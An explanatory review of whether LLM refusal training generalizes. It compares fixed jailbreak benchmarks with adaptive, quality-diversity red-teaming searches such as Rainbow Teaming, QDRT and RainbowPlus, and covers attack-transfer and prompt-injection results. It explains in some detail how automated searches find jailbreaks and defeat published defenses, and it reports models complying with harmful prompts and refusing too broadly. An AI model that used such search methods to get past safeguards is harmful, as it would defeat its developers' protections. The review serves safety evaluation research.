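# Whether safety training generalizes to inputs found by open-ended search

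## Refusal training and what it means for it to generalize

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes instructions for fraud. A model trained only to be helpful will tend to provide those instructions when asked. Developers therefore add refusal training, which is fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen body of material) that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An input that makes the model comply anyway is called a jailbreak, and the organized search for such inputs is called red teaming.

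Developers can't train a model on every harmful request, so refusal training is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that the model also refuses harmful requests that weren't in its training data. The evidence on this looks contradictory, because a model can refuse nearly every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against a program that searches for attacks on that specific model. Researchers disagree about what causes this gap and whether training on the attacks found by a search would close it or only shift the failures to other attacks. Part of the confusion arises because "generalization" refers to at least four different tests.

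### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate example refusals that developers have paired with harmful requests. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, point out that a fixed set of example answers becomes outdated in two ways. The developer's rules change, and answers taken from an older, weaker model can degrade a newer one.

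A further stage trains the model with rewards instead of examples to copy. In Anthropic's early version, crowdworkers tried to bait the model into harmful answers and marked which of two candidate replies was less harmful. A separate "preference model" learned to predict those marks, and its scores became the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The assistant learned to be evasive, and this generalized much too widely. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, and that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after encountering an objectionable question.

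Their alternative replaces the human labels with a model's. The model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of replies using the same list of about ten principles, and those comparisons train the preference model. The principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels, but for its harmful requests the method still drew on the crowdworkers' earlier attempts to bait a model.

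In both procedures, the written rules only help decide which answers score well, so the model has to infer the rules from the scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly. Developers show the model the relevant policy text alongside a request and let it reason about how to respond. They then delete the policy from the record and fine-tune the model on the rest, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. A reward model with access to the policy then grades answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike the training examples. Its main jailbreak result was a score on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark.

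In 2025 OpenAI also changed the training target. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a refusal-trained model, two wordings of the same technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the neutral wording but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Their new training method, which was used for GPT-5, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. An unsafe answer therefore scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. A model trained this way still has to recognize what it must not provide, so the question of whether its training generalizes still applies.

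### Fixed test sets and the attack success rate

To test whether refusal training worked, researchers need harmful requests that the model did not train on. One source is a curated red-team set, a fixed collection of attack prompts written or selected in advance and reused across models. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 "behaviors", each a harmful thing a user might ask for, based on the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies. Of these, 400 are in text and 110 come with an image. The set is split into 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning on the test behaviors or on anything that means the same. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 behaviors, a little under half of them from older sets, and matches each with a harmless request on the same subject to expose models that refuse by keyword.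 It also includes a public store of jailbreaks that later researchers can replay. Current models do well on plain tests of this sort. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests at a high rate, while its rate of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) was among the lowest of any recent model.

Curated sets of test requests can include some that are not clearly forbidden. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read 160 supposedly forbidden requests from a large jailbreak comparison and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Test sets are also sometimes reused for training. Irpan and colleagues built training data from HarmBench, which is reasonable, but a model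 trained on HarmBench needs to be tested on a different benchmark.

The usual score is the attack success rate. For $N$ attack prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each aimed at a harmful request $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and $J$ is the judge, the person, model or classifier that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The figure depends on the whole arrangement, fallible judge included. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens (word fragments) the model may write could shift it by up to 30 percent under the string-matching judges of earlier work.

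It also depends on how often the attacker may try. If $x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th attempt at request $i$, the best-of-$k$ rate counts a request as lost when any of $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k}J\big(f(x_{i,j}),y_i\big).$$

Suppose two models are tested on ten requests they should refuse. Model A complies with each request one time in ten, while Model B always complies with one particular request and never with the other nine. A score based on one attempt per request does not distinguish them, because both have an expected compliance rate of 10 percent. With ten attempts per request, the expected share of requests that the model complies with at least once is 65 percent for A, since $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$, but still 10 percent for B.

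Published comparisons have mixed up single-attempt success rates with rates that allow many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 percent on a Llama 2 model and an older method scored 31 percent. The new method had picked the most promising of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the older one had sampled a single answer. They then sent the same 160 requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. The judge counted at least one answer as harmful for 83 percent of the requests. The published single-attempt figure for that model and those requests was 31 percent, under a slightly different judge.

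Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, follows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, never succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

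### Four tests that share a name

A developer who reports that refusal training generalizes may have run any of four tests.

The mildest test of generalization uses new prompts from the training distribution. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built a search that fills an archive with the best attack it finds for each combination of topic and style. They collected fifteen archives of attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, fine-tuned the model to refuse the attacks in twelve of them, and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on those three fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. The test prompts were new, but the same search had produced them against the same model, in the same categories.

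A tester can also vary the type of harm, for example by checking whether a model that learned to refuse help with fraud also refuses help with harassment. HarmBench's ban on tuning to anything equivalent to a test behavior only partly achieves this, because a new behavior in a familiar category is a smaller change from the training data than a category the training left out.

Another test of generalization keeps the subject of the request the same and changes the family of attack. Irpan and colleagues distinguish a "clean" request from a "wrapped" one, which puts the same request inside, for example, a role-play. A model may refuse the clean request but answer the wrapped one. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports an encouraging result for a defense that rescales selected attention heads (components through which a model relates one word to others). After training on plain harmful requests alone,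 the defense rejected 96.44 percent of attacks on average, compared with 96.58 percent after training on three families of attack. Over-refusal was about 10 percent in both cases. However, the attacks came from fixed collections, and none of them adapted to the defended model.

The remaining test is adaptive search against the finished model, in which a procedure uses the model's responses to choose its next attack. Samvelyan and colleagues ran such a search on the model they had just fine-tuned. After fine-tuning, the success rate of PAIR, an attack method absent from the training data in which a second language model keeps refining its prompts, had dropped from 14 percent to zero. But in a fresh 2,000-iteration run of their own search, 39 percent of the attacks in the resulting archive succeeded. That is far below the original 92 percent, but more than a hundred times the 0.3 percent success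 rate of the held-out archives against the same model.

Developers now report some of these tests separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. It performed similarly to its predecessor in longer conversations, and it had the best result of any Claude model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. A single score for how well the model's safety training generalizes would hide these differences.

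### Average risk and search risk

Let $h_f(x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$. A test on new prompts from a fixed distribution $D$ estimates an average:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[h_f(x)\big].$$

A search has no $D$. It has an algorithm $A$, which picks each prompt after seeing the earlier responses, and a budget of $B$ queries. For a given harmful request $y$, its risk is the chance that it gets through before the budget runs out:

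$$R_{\text{search}}(f;A,B)=\Pr\big[J(f(x_t),y)=1\ \text{for some}\ t\le B\big],\qquad x_{t+1}=A\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_t,f(x_t)\big).$$

Chao and colleagues define jailbreaking as finding a prompt, among all possible token sequences, whose response a judge labels harmful. Their definition sets no search budget.

The average limits an attacker who draws prompts at random from $D$. With $B$ draws, the attacker succeeds with probability at most $B\cdot R_{\text{avg}}$, so if the average is one in ten thousand, the chance of success in a hundred draws is at most 1 percent. An adaptive attacker draws from other distributions, so the bound must be multiplied by the largest ratio of any prompt's probability under the attacker's distribution to its probability under $D$. That ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the attacker uses a prompt that $D$ never produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound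 gives no limit.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ different prompts of twenty tokens. If a model failed on one in $10^{60}$ of them, there would be $10^{30}$ failures, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one. Experiments are needed to determine whether a search can reach them. An adaptive search would do no better than random sampling if the model's answers didn't indicate which prompts were closer to a failure.

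Evidently, a search can find useful hints in a model's responses even when the model refuses. Chao and colleagues tested four attacks on one Llama 2 model, using the same 100 behaviors and the same judge. A popular hand-written template and PAIR both failed on every behavior. A method that uses the model's internal gradients to adjust a suffix succeeded on 3 percent. Random search, which makes small changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying, succeeded on 90 percent. It started from a hand-tuned template and a precomputed suffix, and the reported average of 25 queries doesn't include that preparation. Still, it succeeded against a model so cautious that it refused more than 60 percent of the harmless requests in the same benchmark.

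A failed search shows only that one algorithm with one budget found nothing. After 6,000 attempts at prompt injection against an assistant had failed, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote that this did not guarantee the assistant was safe from someone with a more sophisticated approach.

### Five hundred refusals and one failure

Suppose a model refuses all 500 prompts in a fixed set. A search then uses the model's answers to construct a new prompt, and the model complies with it. Did the refusal training generalize?

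If the 500 prompts were independent draws from some distribution, and the model had trained on none of them, then the average failure rate over that distribution is below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence (at a rate of 0.6 percent, the model would refuse all 500 only one time in twenty). The failure on the 501st prompt does not contradict this, because that prompt did not come from the same distribution. Reporting a new failure rate of 1 in 501 would combine two different measurements. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because people chose the prompts in a curated set, often by adapting older sets, so the 0.6 percent bound is optimistic.

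Whether the training generalized across topics and attack families depends on what the 501st prompt contains. A tester can check by sending the same request in plain form. If the model refuses it, the training covered the subject but failed on the form of the attack. If the model complies, the 500 earlier prompts missed a subject. Against adaptive search, the training failed at the budget the search used, regardless of how many prompts the model had refused before.

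The failure matters little if it depends on a string that took a million queries to find, works for a single request and breaks when one word changes. It matters much more if a wrapping also works on the original 500 requests, because anyone can copy it. Once it circulates, the attack success rate on those requests rises from zero to nearly 100% without any change in the model.

Most users never run a search, so the average refusal rate seems to be the right figure for accidental harm and idle curiosity. It is a poor measure of how well refusal training prevents misuse, because the people the training most needs to stop have a reason to keep trying. Adding the 501st prompt to the training data and reporting 501 refusals out of 501 does little to fix this. A new search, run from the start with the same budget, would show improvement if it took longer to find the next failure or did not find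 one.

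## How open-ended and quality-diversity search works

Quality-diversity search looks for many solutions that all score well but differ in features the researcher has chosen. By contrast, a search that stops at its first success gives a developer one failure to repair. If the next search stops at a near copy of the same attack, the developer has learned little about how far the refusal training generalizes.

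The method comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers apply it to problems such as robot design. It needs two functions. The fitness function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\mathbb{R}$ gives each solution $x$ a score, and the feature descriptor $d:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Z}$ records what kind of solution it is. For every feature value $z$, the search looks for

$$x^*_z=\arg\max_{x\,:\,d(x)=z} f(x).$$

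Ordinary optimization looks for the single $x$ with the highest $f$. In red teaming, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all prompts, $f$ measures how harmful the model's response is, and $d(x)$ might be a pair of labels such as "fraud" and "role play". Quality-diversity search keeps a prompt that draws only a mildly harmful answer if it has the highest $f$ of any known prompt with the same labels.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

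Keeping inferior solutions can help a search because the score can lead it in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but you have to push them together first to get free. They call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. The intermediate solutions that do lead to the goal are "stepping stones", and for an ambitious goal it is hard to predict what they will look like.

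Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a solution for behaving differently from earlier ones. It measures how empty the surrounding region of behavior is:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest neighbors of $x$ among the current population and an archive of past discoveries. Solutions with a high $\rho$ get to reproduce, and those above a threshold enter the archive permanently. A simulated two-legged robot at first earns credit for falling over in a new way. Once it has run through the ways of falling, it has to stay up for a while to do anything new. In mazes with dead ends close to the exit, novelty search needed significantly fewer evaluations to reach the exit than a search rewarded for getting near it.

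Novelty alone is a poor guide when there are too many ways to be different, and there is no shortage of novel prompts that a model answers harmlessly. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, brought the score back but made each solution compete only with others of its own kind. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides each feature into a limited number of values, so that the combinations form a grid. It then works as follows:

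1. Generate some random solutions, compute the fitness and features of each, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the fitter one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a randomly altered copy of its solution, or combine two solutions.
3. Compute the fitness and features of the new solution.
4. If the matching cell is empty or its occupant is less fit, store the new solution there. Otherwise discard it.
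5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The altered copy can land in a different cell from its parent. A small change to a mediocre heavy robot might produce the best light robot so far, so a solution in any cell can lead to better solutions in others. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than searching each cell separately did.

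Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. Likewise, in red teaming, a cell without a successful attack may mean that the model is robust or only that the search was weak.

### How Rainbow Teaming adapts the algorithm to prompts

For their main safety experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, so a full archive holds 100 prompts. Random changes to a sentence mostly produce nonsense, unlike random noise added to a robot's measurements, so Rainbow Teaming uses a language model, Llama 2 70B, as its "mutator". The mutator rewrites an existing prompt twice, first to fit a new risk category and then a new attack style.

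MAP-Elites alters a solution and then checks which cell it belongs in. Rainbow Teaming picks the cell first and instructs the mutator to write a prompt for it. This avoids the need for a classifier to sort prompts into cells, which could make mistakes, and it prevents the mutator from skipping whole categories. But the algorithm files the new prompt under the chosen cell without checking that it fits, so a prompt filed under one style may be written in another. Risk categories get some checking afterwards, because one of the two evaluators, the safety classifier Llama Guard, counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the assigned category.

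Choosing the destination first also lets the search concentrate on weak cells. If $F(z)$ is the fitness of the prompt now in cell $z$, the chance of choosing that cell is

$$p(z)\propto e^{-F(z)/t},$$

with $t$ set to 0.1. Fitness here is the probability that Llama Guard assigns to the response being unsafe. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, which would favor the strongest cells, but the comment beside it and the main text both describe a bias toward weak ones.)

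A similarity filter then compares each new prompt with its parent using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The filter discards new prompts that score above 0.6, which removes about 24 percent of them.

The remaining candidates go to the target model. A judge model compares each response with the response to the prompt currently in the destination cell and picks the more harmful one. The judge repeats the comparison several times, swapping the order of the responses because a model's preference can depend on which comes first, and the majority choice is used.

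Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons over scores partly because a score has a maximum. They tested a version that used Llama Guard's probability to decide which prompt to keep. Its scores quickly reached the maximum, and the archive rarely changed after that. Its attacks scored higher than the standard version's when Llama Guard judged them but lower when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes.

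Each iteration calls the mutator model twice, the target once and the judge four times. Each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run of 2,000 iterations tries tens of thousands of prompts to fill 100 cells. The fresh search that still found successful attacks on the fine-tuned model was a run of this size.

### One update on a small grid

Suppose the grid has only two topics, A and B, and two styles, 1 and 2. Each cell already holds a prompt, with these fitness values:

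| | Style 1 | Style 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Topic B | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The search picks a parent at random, with every cell equally likely. Say it picks the prompt for topic A in style 1. It then picks a destination. Under the formula, the weakest cell, topic B in style 2, has about an 87 percent chance of being picked.

The mutator rewrites the parent for topic B and then for style 2. The new prompt shares little wording with its parent, so it passes the filter, and the target model responds to it. The judge compares this response with the one stored for the old prompt in the destination cell. It picks the new response in three comparisons out of four, so the new prompt replaces the old one. Llama Guard rates the new response at 0.5, which raises the cell's fitness from 0.2 to 0.5.

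The parent keeps its own cell. The new prompt is much less effective than its parent, so a search for the single best attack would have discarded it. This search keeps it because it only had to be more effective than a prompt rated 0.2, and it can now become a parent itself. The weakest cell is now topic A in style 2, which has about a 66 percent chance of being the next destination.

### Stepping stones and near-duplicates

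Samvelyan and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm to test which ones mattered. One reduced version wrote every prompt from scratch for a risk category and then applied an attack style, without using earlier prompts as stepping stones. The other reused earlier prompts but mutated each one only within its own cell. The full algorithm had a higher attack success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B than either reduced version.

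A similar effect appeared outside safety, in a search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. When the search used earlier questions as stepping stones, it filled 97 percent of the grid, with a mean fitness of 0.91. When it wrote each question from scratch, it filled 90 percent, with a mean fitness of 0.79.

The result for mutation within a cell matters most for refusal training. Carrying a prompt from one topic to another helps, which suggests that a model's failures on different topics are related. If so, an attacker can adapt one successful prompt to many topics, but training against that prompt might also protect many topics at once.

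Removing the similarity filter raised the attack success rate from 0.92 to 0.99. It also raised self-BLEU, which measures how much the prompts in an archive overlap, from 0.42 to 0.79. The risk categories and styles are not mutually exclusive, so without the filter the search could put nearly the same effective prompt in many cells. The resulting 100 prompts contain far fewer distinct attacks, which the success rate doesn't measure. A developer who trained on them would be giving the model many similar examples.

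### Searches for one attack, and trained attackers

PAIR refines prompts for one harmful request at a time. Tree of Attacks with Pruning does the same but explores several branches of rewrites and drops the unpromising ones. Genetic algorithms maintain a population of prompts, but usually to find a single best one. These methods suit a tester who wants a particular answer from the model. To survey the model's weaknesses, the tester has to supply a list of requests and run the method on each.

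Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on the 100 behaviors in JailbreakBench. Rainbow Teaming produced 1,000 prompts, and a version of PAIR that used the same mutator model produced 2,000. According to Llama Guard, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 behaviors and PAIR on 11. JailbreakBench's own classifier was much stricter, counting 7 behaviors for Rainbow Teaming and 1 for that version of PAIR, though an earlier version of PAIR had succeeded on 4. Rainbow Teaming did better under both classifiers, but the margin depended heavily on which one was used. Its prompts were also more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74 for PAIR.

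Another approach trains the attacker. Instead of storing prompts in an archive, researchers use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model $\pi_\theta$ until the prompts it writes tend to succeed. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta,\ y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

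Here $p$ is the target model, $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for its response $y$, and the second term penalizes the attacker for moving too far from its starting model. Once trained, the attacker can produce new prompts with little compute. However, the objective doesn't reward variety. An attacker that finds one reliable trick gets the highest reward by repeating it, and attackers trained this way do tend to produce very similar prompts.

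The method that Wang and colleagues propose, QDRT, adds a grid to this kind of training. The grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and they divide the styles among four attackers. At each step an attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, and its reward is the expected value of

$$p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y),$$

where the first two factors are a judge's estimates that the attack really has the requested category and style. Because the three factors are multiplied, a successful attack of the wrong kind earns almost nothing. This supplies the check on style that Rainbow Teaming lacks, although it depends on a language model's ability to recognize styles.

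Wang and colleagues measure the result by coverage, the share of cells that contain a prompt, and by QD-score, the sum of the harmfulness scores over all cells. They report improvements of about 28 percent in coverage and 26 percent in QD-score over earlier trained attackers. Neither measure shows how many different weaknesses the prompts exploit, since a single trick could succeed in many cells.

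Rainbow Teaming and QDRT search against a target that doesn't change during the run. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts quality-diversity red teaming, which optimizes only one side, with self-play, in which attacker and defender both learn.

### Later changes to the archive

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so a better attack replaces the previous one even if the two work differently. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts and adds every candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. In a run against Ministral 8B, it collected about 10,400 unique prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Comparing each candidate with every stored prompt would be too slow with that many prompts, so RainbowPlus goes back to scoring prompts individually.

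That choice brings back the problem that Samvelyan and colleagues found with scores. Dang and colleagues used a small version of Llama Guard to guide the search and a larger version to count successes. Two versions of the same classifier may well share mistakes, so this is a weak check for the kind of overfitting found using GPT-4 in the earlier experiment. They also measured diversity only on a variant that keeps one prompt per cell, because the calculation took too much computation for the full archive. No two of the 10,400 prompts are identical, but it is therefore unclear how many different attacks they represent.

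Their own run of Rainbow Teaming did much worse than the original experiments, which had success rates of 90 percent or more. Its success rate was 54 percent on Ministral 8B with one set of starting prompts, and under 3 percent on Gemma 2 9B with another. The comparison isn't direct, since the target models were different, the run was half as long, and the mutator had 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat Rainbow Teaming as an attack of fixed strength.

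*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves descriptions of attacks instead of their wording. Each description specifies, among other things, one of six strategies and one of six ways of encoding the text, and templates turn it into a prompt. The search sorts attacks into a grid by strategy, encoding and six ranges of prompt length, which gives 216 cells. It filled 36 of them and stopped filling new ones around generation 20 of 30. Since the templates largely determine a prompt's length, many of the remaining cells may be impossible to fill.

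The study was small, with a population of 30, and its judge mainly checked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12 percent of a sample of responses. Its result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet does illustrate that a search needs differences in score. Every strategy tried on that model got the same middling score, for an ambiguous response, so the algorithm had no better cells to build on. Mitra suggests that the model's style of refusal deprived the search of useful information. A finer judge might have found differences among those responses, and Mitra does not claim that a larger search would have failed.

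Researchers still use grids defined in advance. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) uses the same six strategies and six encodings, with harm category as the third dimension. *T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to models that use tools, and its judge checks whether the model's sequence of actions achieved the harmful goal.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) grouped similar prompts into "species" during the search, instead of using a grid, and used the species to choose parents. Their method builds on an earlier system from *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026). It lets new kinds of attack emerge without anyone naming them beforehand, but it requires a definition of similarity.

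They tried two measures of similarity. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The other uses a language model to judge whether two prompts logically imply each other. They combined each measure with two ways of forming species. The first requires every member to resemble the species' fittest member. The second links prompts in chains, so two very different prompts can share a species if enough intermediate prompts connect them.

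In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, linking by embeddings put only 1.7 percent of the grouped prompts in a species with the wrong topic. Linking by logical implication put 81 percent in the wrong place, mostly in one huge species. Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run:

| Similarity measure | How species form | Median number of species | Median fitness of top 50 prompts |
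|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Resemblance to fittest member | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Logical implication | Resemblance to fittest member | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Logical implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |

The fitness differences were too uncertain to rank the two ways of forming species. The search that ended with about two species had the joint-highest median fitness, and many of its best prompts were variants of a few starting prompts. Having more species didn't reliably make the top prompts more varied. In all four combinations, the top 50 prompts became more alike as the search went on, so removing the grid did not stop the search from converging.

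### Whether a search over a fixed grid is open-ended

Samvelyan and colleagues call Rainbow Teaming "open-ended" and cite Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who give the term a formal definition. It depends on an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

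$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always improves the prediction:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An open-ended system keeps surprising an observer, and its earlier outputs help the observer predict later ones. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because it stops being surprising once the observer has learned the statistics of static. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

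Rainbow Teaming soon stops being novel to an observer who tracks only the labels, because the researchers listed all 100 combinations of category and style before the search began. An observer who reads the prompts themselves might be surprised for longer. Pairwise judging helps sustain that surprise because it lets the search keep replacing prompts even after every cell holds a successful attack. But a replacement only has to draw a more harmful response than the old prompt did, so it could still be entirely predictable.

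Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world, whose novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. Another is POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents that learn to cross them. POET's novelty will level off once the agents can handle every terrain its settings can describe. Rainbow Teaming's grid of attack categories imposes a similar limit, so the method can be open-ended for a limited time at most. Showing even that would require testing how well observers can predict its later prompts from its earlier ones. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed and suggest that future versions could discover new ones automatically.

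"Quality-diversity search" is therefore a more accurate name than "open-ended search" for most of these methods. The distinction matters for interpreting negative results, because a search over a fixed grid provides little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

A search that met the full definition could still miss serious failures, because a system can keep producing surprises without exploring everything. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that they count as open-ended. It improved by playing against itself and kept finding strategies that were new to human experts. But other researchers later used an adversarial search to find ways of beating programs of the same type, and some of these strategies were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

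## How far results on fixed test sets and under search differ

To measure the gap between results on fixed test sets and under search, a researcher would ideally keep the model, the harmful requests and the judge the same, and change only how the attacks are chosen. Most published experiments also vary something else, often in ways that make the gap look larger than it is.

### Reusing attacks on a different model

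After 2,000 iterations, about 92 percent of the attacks in Rainbow Teaming's archives succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The rate was 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues also found rates of at least 90 percent against the larger Llama 2 models. Adding an old system prompt that told Llama 2-chat 7B to be safe lowered the rate to 51 percent, but Meta had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

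These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and aren't directly comparable with a score on a curated set. An archive holds only the best prompt found for each cell, so the 92 percent success rate covers only those prompts. The search could also choose its own harmful request within each category. When Samvelyan and colleagues took the requests from JailbreakBench instead, the search succeeded on fewer than half of them, even under the more lenient classifier.

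The transfer experiment by Samvelyan and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. Once a search ends, its archive is a fixed test set for any other model. They tested the archives collected against each of four models on the other models and on GPT-4o. They sampled four responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if Llama Guard judged any of them unsafe. The table gives the success rates in percent.

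| Attacks found against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, attacks kept about half their success rate when they moved to a new model, but the results varied widely. Only 1 percent of the attacks in the Mistral archives worked on Llama 2-chat 7B, so a tester who had only those archives would conclude that the model was almost perfectly safe. When the same algorithm searched against Llama 2-chat itself, 95 percent of the attacks it found worked. Both tests used the same grid, judge and number of responses per prompt, so the difference comes from which model the search had adapted to.

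Attacks carried over better from the more robust models to the less robust ones than the other way around, probably because simple attacks work on Mistral, so a search against it can fill its archive with them. Curated sets probably become less informative over time for the same reason. People tend to collect prompts that worked on some earlier model, and a newer model can resist all of them without being hard to attack. In the GPT-4o column, the success rate ranges from 12 to 66 percent depending on which archive the tester uses, so a single fixed set can reveal little about a model's robustness.

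### Retesting published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used search to attack twelve published defenses that had done well against fixed attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

Each automated attack repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the target's responses, and uses the promising prompts to propose more. One version is a search based on MAP-Elites, with a language model as the mutator and a grid that sorts prompts by length and diversity. A second language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a pass/fail score would not show which failed attempts came closer to success. Another version uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they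 thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

Of the defenses tested, Circuit Breakers is the closest to refusal training. It trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and the reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100 percent success rate against it on HarmBench. The search also got past most of the separate filter models that Nasr and colleagues tested.

Their clearest side-by-side figures are for prompt injection. They used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, such as booking travel, while reading text that an attacker has tampered with. The static attack was a template that comes with the benchmark. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. These are the results for models without any added defense:

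| Model | Success of static template | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

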